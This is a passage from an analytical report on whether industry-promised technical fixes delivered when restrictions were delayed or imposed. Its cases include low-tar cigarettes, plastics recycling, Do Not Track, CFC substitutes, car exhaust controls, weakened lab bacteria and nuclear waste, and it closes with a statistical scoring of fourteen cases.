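Cigarette makers promoted filters in the 1950s, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Filtered brands grew from a tiny share of the American market in 1950 to more than half by 1960. Brands with low "tar", the sticky particles left when smoke cools, followed in the 1960s and 1970s.

The promise of low-tar cigarettes is less closely tied to a restriction than the others, because no American government was about to ban cigarettes. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) planned to require strong warnings on packs and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress replaced the FTC's rule with a milder warning on packs only. Cigarettes that seemed safer made stricter laws look less urgent, but their main effect was probably on smokers, many of whom switched brands when they might have quit.

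Health officials encouraged the change. From the late 1960s the National Cancer Institute, the federal government's cancer research agency, ran its own programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette. It seemed reasonable that less tar would mean less cancer, and the FTC had a standard way of measuring tar:

1. A machine draws a puff of 35 millilitres from a lit cigarette over two seconds.
2. It takes another puff every minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length.
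3. The smoke passes through a glass-fibre pad that traps the particles.
4. A technician weighs what is on the pad and subtracts the water and nicotine. The rest is tar.

By this measure, cigarettes improved. The sales-weighted average for American cigarettes fell from nearly 40 milligrams of tar in the mid-1950s to about 12 in 1998.

However, people do not smoke the way the machine does. Smokers addicted to nicotine tend to seek their usual dose. If a cigarette supplies less per puff, they can take larger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or light another cigarette. Researchers call this compensation. The extra smoke also brings extra tar.

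The design of low-tar cigarettes also made it easy for smokers to compensate. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, through which the testing machine sucked in air along with the smoke. David Burns, the senior editor of the National Cancer Institute's review of the evidence, told CancerNetwork that the holes were exactly where smokers could cover them with their lips or fingers. If half of each puff is air from the holes, a smoker who covers them all gets about twice as much smoke from a puff of the same size. The machine never covers them, so the rating on the packet stays low.

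The National Cancer Institute published the review in 2001 as *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13*. It attributed the mistake partly to health authorities, who had "dramatically underestimated" how well manufacturers could design cigarettes that scored low on the machine but delivered much more to a person. It found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Lung cancer death rates among older smokers had kept rising for decades while measured tar fell.

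Some earlier studies had found a lower risk among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar brands. But many of these people also cared more about their health than other smokers did, and more of them later quit. Studies that compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day could also miss the harm to anyone who had responded to a weaker brand by smoking more.

Filters may have helped somewhat. A 2004 BMJ study by Harris, Thun and colleagues followed about 940,000 American adults for six years. Men who smoked unfiltered cigarettes with the highest tar ratings had a 44% higher risk of dying from lung cancer than men who smoked medium-tar filtered brands. But among filtered brands, low and very low tar ratings made no difference to that risk, and most people who switched to a "light" cigarette already smoked a filtered brand.

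In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in a civil racketeering case that the main American tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades. She found that they had known smokers made up for lower nicotine by inhaling more, and had still marketed light and low-tar brands as less harmful, partly to keep worried smokers from quitting. The companies answered that they had used the government's own test, that health officials had asked them for lower tar, and that smokers could vary in how much they inhaled from any brand. The first two points are true, but they are a weaker defence because the companies had not told the officials what they knew about how people smoked these cigarettes.

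Kessler barred the companies from using words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered them to publish corrections. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. That year Congress passed a law banning these words on all cigarettes from June 2010, unless the Food and Drug Administration had approved the claim. The European Union had banned them in 2003. After years of argument about the wording, the companies began running the corrections in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

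### Plastics recycling

In the late 1980s American towns were short of landfill space, and several turned against plastic packaging. Suffolk County in New York voted in 1988 to ban some plastic food containers and bags. Minneapolis and St Paul passed ordinances in 1989 against food packaging that was not returnable, degradable or recyclable. The exception for recyclable packaging gave manufacturers a strong reason to show that they could recycle their products.

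Polystyrene makers, whose foam cups and boxes were a frequent target, set up a joint recycling company in 1989. They aimed to recycle a quarter of polystyrene food packaging by 1995 but fell far short. Trade groups also ran national advertising about recycling and helped pay for local collection schemes.

Recycling plastic is harder than recycling steel or glass. Someone has to collect the waste, separate it by type, wash off the food, shred it and melt it into pellets. Plastics, dyes and additives come in thousands of combinations, most of which do not mix well. Melting also shortens the long molecules that make plastic strong, so manufacturers often add new plastic or turn old packaging into less demanding products, such as carpet fibre. The pellets also have to compete with new plastic, which is often cheaper, especially when the oil price is low.

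People in the industry knew about these problems before the advertising began. In 2020 the American broadcasters NPR and PBS reported on documents from the industry's archives, including a 1974 speech in which an insider expressed "serious doubt" that recycling plastic could ever pay. The Center for Climate Integrity, which supports lawsuits against oil companies, published more documents in 2024. According to notes from a 1994 meeting with a plastics trade group, an Exxon Chemical executive said the company was committed to recycling activities but "not committed to the results".

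These documents show that some executives doubted the economics and that at least one did not feel bound by the targets, but not that everyone in the industry thought recycling was hopeless. The campaigners chose the most damaging lines from several decades of records, and manufacturers did spend money on plants and research. But the companies told the public much more about what recycling might achieve than about their doubts.

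In a 2025 study in *Communications Earth & Environment*, Houssini, Li and Tan found that only 9.5% of the 400 million tonnes of plastic produced worldwide in 2022, or about 38 million tonnes, came from recycled material. The same 38 million tonnes equalled 14% of the roughly 268 million tonnes of plastic that people threw away that year. Production is larger than waste because much plastic, in buildings and cars for instance, stays in use for years.

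The study also found that about 28% of the waste went to sorting plants, but only about half of that became recycled plastic. A country can therefore accurately report collecting twice as much plastic for recycling as it actually recycles.

Some plastics are recycled far more than the average. The Environmental Protection Agency put the overall US plastics recycling rate at 8.7% in 2018, but the rate for drinks bottles made of PET, a clear plastic that is easy to identify and melt, was about 29%. Countries that charge a deposit on bottles do far better, and Norway and Germany recover around nine in ten. Recycling therefore works best when a law makes somebody pay for the return of the bottle.

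The industry says the old documents describe old technology. It now promotes "advanced" or chemical recycling, which uses heat or solvents to break plastic down into raw materials and can in principle handle mixed and dirty waste that ordinary recycling cannot. ExxonMobil said in 2024 that it had processed more than 60 million pounds (about 27,000 tonnes) of plastic waste this way, which is roughly 0.01% of the plastic the world throws away in a year. Some of the output is burned as fuel.

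In September 2024 California sued ExxonMobil, accusing it of misleading the public about recycling for half a century. The complaint also covers the newer technology, alleging that 92% of the waste ExxonMobil processes this way does not become new plastic. The company replied that California's officials had known for decades that their recycling system was ineffective and had failed to act. In January 2025 it sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and several environmental groups for defamation. California will have to prove deception, and low recycling rates alone don't establish that.

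Governments did eventually ban some plastic products. The European Union banned plastic cutlery, plates and straws and foam food containers from July 2021, and many American states and cities have banned thin shopping bags or foam containers. None of these laws limits the total amount of plastic. Talks on a global treaty on plastic pollution ended without agreement in Geneva in August 2025, largely because oil-producing countries opposed any limit on production and preferred to focus on waste management, including recycling.

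### Do Not Track

A web page usually contains content from several companies. When a browser fetches an advertisement, the advertising company can read a cookie, a small identifying file it stored in the browser earlier. The company can then recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and build a record of what its owner reads and buys.

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask companies not to track them. When it was on, the browser added a short line, "DNT: 1", to every request it sent. The line did not block cookies or hide the user's IP address, and companies could ignore it.

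Do Not Track was easy to build, and Firefox and Internet Explorer both offered it in 2011. At the time, the United States was considering making it compulsory. The FTC had endorsed the idea in December 2010, and in May 2011 Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill that would have required the commission to write binding rules.

At the White House on 23 February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of trade associations, promised that its members would respect a Do Not Track setting in browsers. It expected to have this working within about nine months. The companies involved delivered almost 90% of American advertising based on people's browsing. They could still collect data for purposes such as market research, but the promise had some force because the FTC can take action against a company that breaks a public promise.

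The Do Not Track promise failed because advertisers and privacy advocates disagreed about what "track" meant. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, had brought companies and privacy advocates together to agree on a definition. Advertisers were willing to stop choosing advertisements based on people's browsing. Privacy advocates wanted them to stop collecting the data, which would have cost advertisers much more.

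In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would have the setting on by default. Advertisers objected that this expressed Microsoft's choice rather than the user's, and the Alliance told its members that they could ignore the signal from that browser. They had some basis for this, because the February undertaking depended on users making a choice. But the arrangement was fragile, because advertisers had little to lose by respecting the setting while few people used it, whereas a popular browser that sent the signal by default threatened a large part of their business.

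The Alliance left the standards group in September 2013. Yahoo, which had respected the Do Not Track signal, stopped in 2014. The group closed in January 2019 because too few of the companies that would have had to apply its standard supported it. In a 2018 survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes on privacy, about a quarter of American adults had switched the setting on, and many did not know that websites were free to ignore it. Apple removed the setting from Safari in 2019, partly because trackers could use the signal to help tell browsers apart. Firefox dropped it in 2025.

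Advertisers defend their record by pointing to their own opt-out scheme, which lets people click a small icon in an advertisement and choose not to see targeted ones. They also argue that targeted advertising pays for free websites. Both points have some force, but the opt-out mainly affected which advertisements people saw, and for years it relied on a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies also erased their choice.

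Congress never passed the Do Not Track bills. In 2013, California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to obey it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis such as consent before they process personal data. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020 and gave residents the right to stop companies from selling their data.

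Later that year a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers introduced a new signal, the Global Privacy Control. It works in almost the same way as Do Not Track, by adding a line to each request, but California treats it as a legally binding opt-out from the sale of data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it, among other things, of ignoring the signal. Colorado and several other states have similar rules. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

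The new signal does less than privacy advocates wanted from Do Not Track. It covers the sale and sharing of data, but a company can still record what people do on its own site. However, it is technically almost identical to Do Not Track, which failed as a voluntary measure, and it became enforceable within a few years of a law that backed it.

### Four different failures

| Promised fix | Did anyone build it? | How did it perform in use? | What happened to the restriction? |
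|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bomb | Reduced fallout, yes; no fallout, never | No army has used one | Testing pause in 1958; partial ban in 1963 |
| Low-tar cigarette | Yes | Smokers took in far more tar than the machine measured | US ban on "light" and "low tar" labels from 2010 |
| Plastics recycling | Yes | 9.5% of plastic made in 2022 came from recycled material | Bans on some products, but no limit on total production |
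| Do Not Track | Yes | Most companies ignored the signal | State laws since 2020 enforce a similar signal |

The absolutely clean bomb is the only one of the four that nobody built. Low-tar cigarettes and Do Not Track both reached millions of people and did not work. The cigarettes, like the M85 bomblet, passed a test that did not resemble ordinary use. Do Not Track sent its signal as designed, but failed because the companies receiving it had no obligation to respond.

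Plastics recycling partly worked, which makes it the hardest of the four to judge. Plastics companies can point to millions of tonnes of recycled bottles, but manufacturers make ten times as much plastic each year. Total production is the better measure, because recycling was supposed to make bans on packaging unnecessary.

Waiting also harmed some people far more than others. Somebody who turned on Do Not Track was no worse off than before, apart from a false sense of privacy, but a smoker who switched to a light brand instead of quitting could lose years of life.

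## When a restriction came first, did the technical fix follow?

Do Not Track failed as a voluntary signal, but a near copy succeeded once California made it binding. In the four cases below, the limit also came before anyone had a proven way to remove the harm. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals arrived about when the chemicals' leading producer had said they could. Catalytic converters reached new American cars in 1975, but the full exhaust standards took effect years late. Weakened bacteria for genetic research took up to two years. California is still waiting for a way to dispose of nuclear waste.

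### Ozone-depleting chemicals

For decades, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

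DuPont owned more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It pledged to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but urged Congress to wait two or three years while scientists investigated (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans.

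The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and two years later the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont had by then identified several substitutes, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. New scientific reports then cut the expected loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. As the threat of regulation faded, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

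In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 DuPont called for an international limit on emissions. The company said that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to bring CFC substitutes to market. It said that with the right incentives, companies could introduce them in volume in "roughly five years", the time needed to test for toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment.

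DuPont said it was following the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too, because CFCs had become a poor business. Their price had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals to be able to make them. A limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, which carbon capture at coal plants lacked. But DuPont wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was asking for ten.

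Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production over roughly a decade. Six months later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Company officials said substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States later moved its date up to the end of 1995.

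DuPont kept to its original estimate. By the end of 1989 its researchers had filed 20 patents for refrigerants based on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The first products went on sale in 1991, five years after the statement, and by the end of 1994 DuPont was making eight blends, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. NIST, the federal standards institute, says the government helped by measuring the properties of possible refrigerants and giving industry the results.

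Many customers found alternatives without waiting for DuPont. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2017 the treaty had ended 99% of the production it controlled. Only about 15% of the old uses had gone over to HFCs and similar chemicals. For the other 85%, users had switched to different technologies, cut leaks or given up products that nobody really needed. Some of these researchers had worked for the treaty's institutions, so they had a stake in its success, but the fall in production is not in dispute.

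DuPont's five-year forecast was therefore for the product it planned to sell. The forecast was accurate but a poor guide to how quickly the world could do without CFCs.

The higher price of the substitutes also mattered less than it seemed. An expert team assembled by the EPA in 1987 estimated their production cost at three to five times the price of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If a refrigerator holds 200 grams of coolant, switching from CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram to a substitute at five times that price raises the cost of the coolant from 30 cents to $1.50.

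HFCs, however, are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in car air conditioners, warms the planet roughly 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. For the CFC it replaced, the figure is around 10,000, so the switch still helped the climate. But HFC use kept growing, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase HFCs down too. Another group of substitutes, the HCFCs, still did some damage to ozone. DuPont had argued that the transition depended on them and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress restricted them anyway in 1990, and the transition went ahead.

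### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut three pollutants from new cars by 90%: hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 1976. Legislators knew that the necessary technology did not exist and thought carmakers would develop it only if the law compelled them to, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association for makers of emission controls. Lawyers call such a law technology-forcing. Tom Cackette, a former California regulator, told Hagerty that carmakers had to invent their equipment, whereas power stations could meet their limits with equipment already on the market.

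The industry replied that the standards were technically impossible, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. Its best hope was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe containing platinum and similar metals. As hot exhaust flows over them, the metals help oxygen turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the metals, so the converter required unleaded petrol at filling stations across the country. Nitrogen oxides are harder to remove because they have to lose oxygen rather than gain it. A "three-way" converter can do both jobs at once, but only if the engine keeps its mixture of air and fuel within a very narrow range, which required an oxygen sensor and electronic controls.

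The Act let the EPA postpone the 1975 standards by one year. The agency refused at first, but an appeals court told it to reconsider. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) dealt with requests from General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and International Harvester. On 11 April the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year but imposed interim standards, with stricter ones for California. Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" that even these were so strict, and Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to get them softened.

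Two years later nearly every carmaker was fitting converters. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that the equipment was expensive but that new-car prices did not seem to reflect its full cost. The rules had only a minor effect on total sales.

The full standards took much longer. Congress granted one delay in 1974, and the EPA granted another in 1975, partly out of concern that converters gave off sulphuric acid. By then the country was in recession and fuel was expensive. According to an article in the Congressional Record, EPA officials felt they now had to weigh clean air against fuel economy, car prices and the finances of an industry that contributed 16% of gross national product. In 1977 Congress changed the timetable again and relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

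| Pollutant | 1970 target, grams per mile | Original model year | When the target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The carmakers may therefore have been right that they could not meet the original dates across their whole range, though nobody made them prove it, but they were wrong that the standards were impossible. The converters did not work perfectly in use, because some drivers destroyed them by filling up with cheaper leaded petrol.

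The deadline slipped repeatedly, but each time the EPA and Congress set an interim limit strict enough to require new equipment, so engineers kept working and the cars on sale became cleaner in the meantime. This outcome was very different from that of the Pentagon's cancelled deadline for cluster munitions.

### Weakened bacteria for genetic research

By 1973 biologists could make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and inserting it into the DNA of another, often *Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium used in laboratories everywhere. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and settle in people's intestines. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists around the world to pause the most worrying experiments, and they did.

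The pause was voluntary, so it was not yet a restriction. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to end it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. Scientists were to clone DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses only in a host that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. They were to put off some experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

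The required hosts did not exist, but the participants were optimistic. One group worked late and by the next morning had a design on paper for a safer virus to carry genes into bacteria. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, volunteered to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly die if it escaped. Berg and colleagues wrote that such strains would become available "in the near future".

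The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules in June 1976 and could withdraw grants from researchers who broke them. Weakened strains were still not available, 16 months after Asilomar, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. Few laboratories had the costly containment rooms either, so most researchers were limited to DNA from frogs, fish and invertebrates. Curtiss's weakened strain, χ1776, appears in a patent application of 27 September 1976, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*. Weakened strains were widely available by February 1977, two years after Asilomar. The Asilomar statement had given no date for them, but the wait was long for a field that had hardly existed two years before the meeting.

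As a safety measure, χ1776 worked well. Curtiss had given it mutations that made it very sensitive to bile and dependent on two nutrients, one of them a building block of its cell wall. Researchers tried to establish it in the guts of germ-free rats and mice, where no other microbes competed with it. They found no living χ1776 in the animals' droppings or tissues up to two months later.

The χ1776 strain was less good as a laboratory tool. A standard method of transferring genes into *E. coli* did not work on it, according to a later patent, *Process for transducing Escherichia coli K12 χ1776*. Scientists eventually abandoned it for strains that were easier to handle, as the 2023 review *Safety by design* notes, though many of today's laboratory strains have milder weaknesses of the same kind.

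By the time χ1776 was in general use, the danger looked much smaller. Curtiss had wanted a wider pause than Berg's, but in April 1977 he wrote that putting foreign DNA into *E. coli* posed no danger to anyone. That June, 50 specialists concluded unanimously that inserted DNA could not make laboratory *E. coli* dangerous. In early 1979 the NIH moved most experiments to the two lowest levels of containment.

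In hindsight, the rules held up valuable research for two years to guard against a risk that barely existed. But nobody could have shown that in 1975, and the Asilomar statement had said that many of the hazards might prove less serious than feared. The rules were also easy to relax. New evidence about the harm, more than the technical fix, ended the need for them.

### California's fifty-year wait

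California enacted its law on nuclear waste in June 1976, days before voters rejected a much stricter measure in a referendum. In 1978 the state's Energy Commission found that nobody had demonstrated a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. That year, San Diego's electricity company dropped its plans for a new nuclear station in the desert.

The federal government did try to provide a disposal site. A 1982 law committed it to start collecting spent fuel from power stations by 31 January 1998, and in 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the project. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work soon afterwards. Power companies sued over the uncollected fuel and have received more than $10 billion in damages.

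In 2026 the United States still had no permanent repository for this fuel, and California's ban still applied. In September 2026 the state ordered an assessment of new nuclear power, which may lead it to reconsider the ban but does not lift it. Two of the four large reactors that the law had exempted, both at Diablo Canyon, were still running.

The ban worked as a restriction, because it kept new reactors from adding to the waste in California. It failed to produce a disposal method partly because it put pressure on electricity companies, which could not provide one. DuPont could develop a new refrigerant and Ford could fit a converter, but only the federal government could open a national waste repository, and it lost very little when California stopped building reactors. The remaining obstacle was also largely political, since engineers can dig a deep repository, as Finland has done, but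 people have to agree to live near it.

### Were the costs lower than forecast?

Supporters of regulation often say that restrictions turn out cheaper than predicted. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, tested this in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). They collected 28 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American, with estimates of direct costs from both before and after the rule took effect. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate.

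The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the 28 rules and too low for only three. But the two main federal agencies, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, often forecast unit costs accurately, such as the cost per factory or per tonne of pollution removed. When they were wrong about unit costs, their forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low.

The two results are compatible because regulators often overestimated how much a rule would achieve, and a rule that achieves less can also cost less in total. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to each install a $1 million filter, but 300 of them have already closed or ignore the rule. The total cost is $700 million instead of $1 billion, even though the agency was right about the price of a filter, and the rule removes less pollution than the agency expected.

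Unit costs were consistently lower than forecast for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let each company find its own cheapest method. Unexpected innovation was an important reason. The best-known example is the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Before the 1990 law, some in the industry forecast prices as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the mid-1990s permits were selling for less than $200. Part of the difference came from cheaper rail freight rather than innovation, because it made low-sulphur coal affordable for more power stations.

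A larger review by the White House budget office in 2005, which compared forecasts with results for 47 federal rules, found less of a pattern. Agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules, underestimated it for 14, and been about right for 11. They overestimated costs only somewhat more often than they underestimated them.

Most of these forecasts came from government agencies. Companies facing a rule have more reason to exaggerate, so their predictions may well be worse, but these two reviews don't show whether they are. Both reviews also cover only rules that took effect. When a government abandons a rule because the costs look ruinous, the forecast can't be checked.

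### Was the fix already near?

The same selection problem affects the four cases. Governments may restrict first mainly where they already expect a technical fix, and such a fix might have arrived without the restriction.

There is much truth in this. DuPont had a list of substitutes six years before it backed a limit on CFCs. The French-born engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, before the Clean Air Act, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. The further off a fix was when the restriction began, the longer it took. Converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were fairly close in 1970, and the full standards for those two pollutants came five to eight years late. The three-way converter was further off, and the original target for nitrogen oxides came 18 years late. A disposal site for nuclear waste was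 further off still and has not arrived.

But in two of these cases a fix within reach had gone unused for years. DuPont made no progress on substitutes for CFCs between the early 1980s and 1986, because CFCs were cheaper and no rule was coming. The converter's history is more troubling. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to keep pollution controls off the market, and they settled without admitting guilt. A California law had required exhaust controls once the state approved two workable devices. The carmakers said they could not have controls ready before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices, all from independent companies, and the carmakers then found they could meet the standard on 1966 models with changes of their own.

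These companies knew the most about what was technically possible and had the least reason to hurry. A restriction could work in these cases because the fix was close, but that does not explain why the fix arrived when it did.

Technical fixes have also arrived while a binding restriction was on hold, and the best example is the replacement of CFCs in spray cans. In 1975, while DuPont was asking the government to wait for more research, the consumer products company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other brands followed and advertised that they had. Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had switched before the federal ban of 1978. The alternatives were cheaper, customers were boycotting the old sprays, and shoppers could easily choose another can. The threat of regulation also helped, since Oregon had passed a ban and federal agencies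 were proposing their own. In most of Europe, which had neither the boycott nor a ban, companies kept filling cans with CFCs. Their industry denied that alternatives were available, even though the sprays it sold in the United States already contained no CFCs.

Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to react, is a more recent case. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised American regulators that they would make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and the regulators held off on a binding rule because of that promise. By the end of 2023 all twenty had kept it, some about a year late. The regulators issued a binding rule only in 2024, and it required much better performance, including braking for pedestrians at night. This promise was easier to keep than most in this report, because the brakes were already on sale and insurers' data showed that they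 prevented crashes. Carmakers could also advertise them to buyers, who had little reason to pay extra for cleaner exhaust.

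## How often were promised fixes delivered?

Emergency braking and CFC-free spray cans are the only fixes so far that arrived roughly on time, worked and came into wide use while a restriction was still pending. The table scores all fourteen cases on the five questions. A question mark means the evidence is thin or a fair-minded person could score the entry the other way.

| Fix | Built? | On time? | Worked as promised? | Widely used? | Restriction in force? |
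|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction pending** | | | | | |
| Self-destructing submunitions | Yes | No? | No | No | Partly: treaty members |
| Self-destructing landmines | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Partly: treaty members |
| Substitutes for landmines | Partly | No | No? | No? | No: US never joined |
| Carbon capture for coal | Yes | No | No? | No | No? |
| Clean bombs | Partly | No | No | No? | Partly: underground tests went on |
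| Low-tar cigarettes | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | Partly: labels only |
| Plastics recycling | Yes | No | No | No | Partly: some products |
| Do Not Track | Yes | No | No | No | Partly: some US states |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes?: rule of 2024 |
| CFC-free spray cans (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Restriction first** | | | | | |
| CFC substitutes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
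| Car exhaust controls | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes, late |
| Weakened laboratory bacteria | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes, then eased |
| Nuclear waste disposal (US) | No | No | – | – | Yes |

Some of the doubt about whether fixes were delivered comes from choosing which promise to judge. Israel had the M85, a self-destructing cluster submunition, before talks on the cluster munitions treaty began, but American manufacturers missed the Pentagon's deadline for a 1% failure rate. Nobody set a date for low-tar cigarettes. For self-destructing mines, the verdict depends on whether a dud that a footstep can no longer set off counts as a failure.

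### What counts as success, and what counts as one case

In the ten cases where the restriction was pending, the fix was fully built in eight and partly built in two. Four fixes arrived on time, although resolving the doubtful entries differently could make that two or five. Only two worked as promised, or five if the doubtful entries for carbon capture and both landmine fixes are counted as successes. A restriction took full effect in at most two cases, but took effect at least partly in eight.

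The two successes are also the weakest candidates for inclusion. Emergency brakes were already on sale when carmakers made their promise, and SC Johnson changed its spray cans without asking for anything in return. Neither counts under a strict definition of "promised fix", which leaves no successes in eight cases.

The delivery rate depends on the unit counted as much as on the definition of delivery. Carbon capture for coal counts as built if the unit is a product, but developers built only one of eight federally funded American projects, and governments and agencies met none of the five policy targets they set for it. Counting by company raises the overall rate from two in ten to 21 in 29, or 72%, because twenty carmakers each promised emergency braking and delivered it. For legislators, the policy promise is usually the right unit, because that is what they received in exchange for delaying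 restrictions.

### How little ten cases can settle

Suppose the two landmine promises count as one case, since the same administration made both. That gives two successes in nine, or 22%. But nine cases are a small sample, and a run of luck could easily have produced one success or four. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A method for small samples, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives these limits:

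(p + z²/2n ± z √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 2/9 and n = 9, the interval is centered at 0.305 and extends 0.242 in each direction, so it runs from about 6% to 55%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √[p(1 − p)/n], would give −5% to 49%, which includes impossible negative rates. If Wilson's method were used on many random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

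Applied to all ten cases, it gives the following:

| Outcome | Best count | Count if doubtful entries change | 95% interval for the best count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in full | 8 of 10 | 8 to 10 | 49% to 94% |
| On time | 4 of 10 | 2 to 5 | 17% to 69% |
| Worked as promised | 2 of 10 | 2 to 5 | 6% to 51% |
| Some restriction took effect | 8 of 10 | 7 to 9 | 49% to 94% |

More cases would narrow the range slowly. Eight successes in 36 cases, the same 22%, would still leave a range of 12% to 38%. The strict count had no successes in eight cases, but its interval reaches 32%, so it doesn't prove that promised fixes never work.

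Sampling error also weakens the table's most striking comparison, between fixes that followed a restriction (three of four worked as promised) and fixes that did not (two of ten). If the order made no difference, at least three of the five successes would still fall in the first group about one time in ten by chance.

### Why the failures are easier to find

The formula assumes a random sample, but these cases are in the table because somebody wrote about them. Broken promises lead to lawsuits, audits and angry campaigns, while fixes that worked are easily forgotten. Critics also compile most of the lists, and their choice of cases can be one-sided even when their facts are right. For example, campaigners against cluster munitions counted the duds, and supporters of lawsuits against oil companies published the plastics documents.

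If failures are recorded more often than successes, the reported success rate can be far too low. Suppose half of all promised fixes work, but historians hear of 80% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. Out of 40 promises, they would find 16 failures and four successes, and would report a success rate of 20%. More research of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around that figure without correcting the bias.

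The bias would be easy to correct for if its size were known, but nobody knows it. The record contains two successes and eight failures, a success-to-failure ratio of 0.25. If a failure is three times as likely as a success to enter the record, the true ratio is 0.75, a success rate of 43%.

Some biases work in the opposite direction. Companies drop many promises so quietly that no critic notices. Restrictions that produced a fix also have admirers. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it succeeded, and the trade association for makers of emission controls wrote one of the histories of the catalytic converter.

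### Aviation's climate targets

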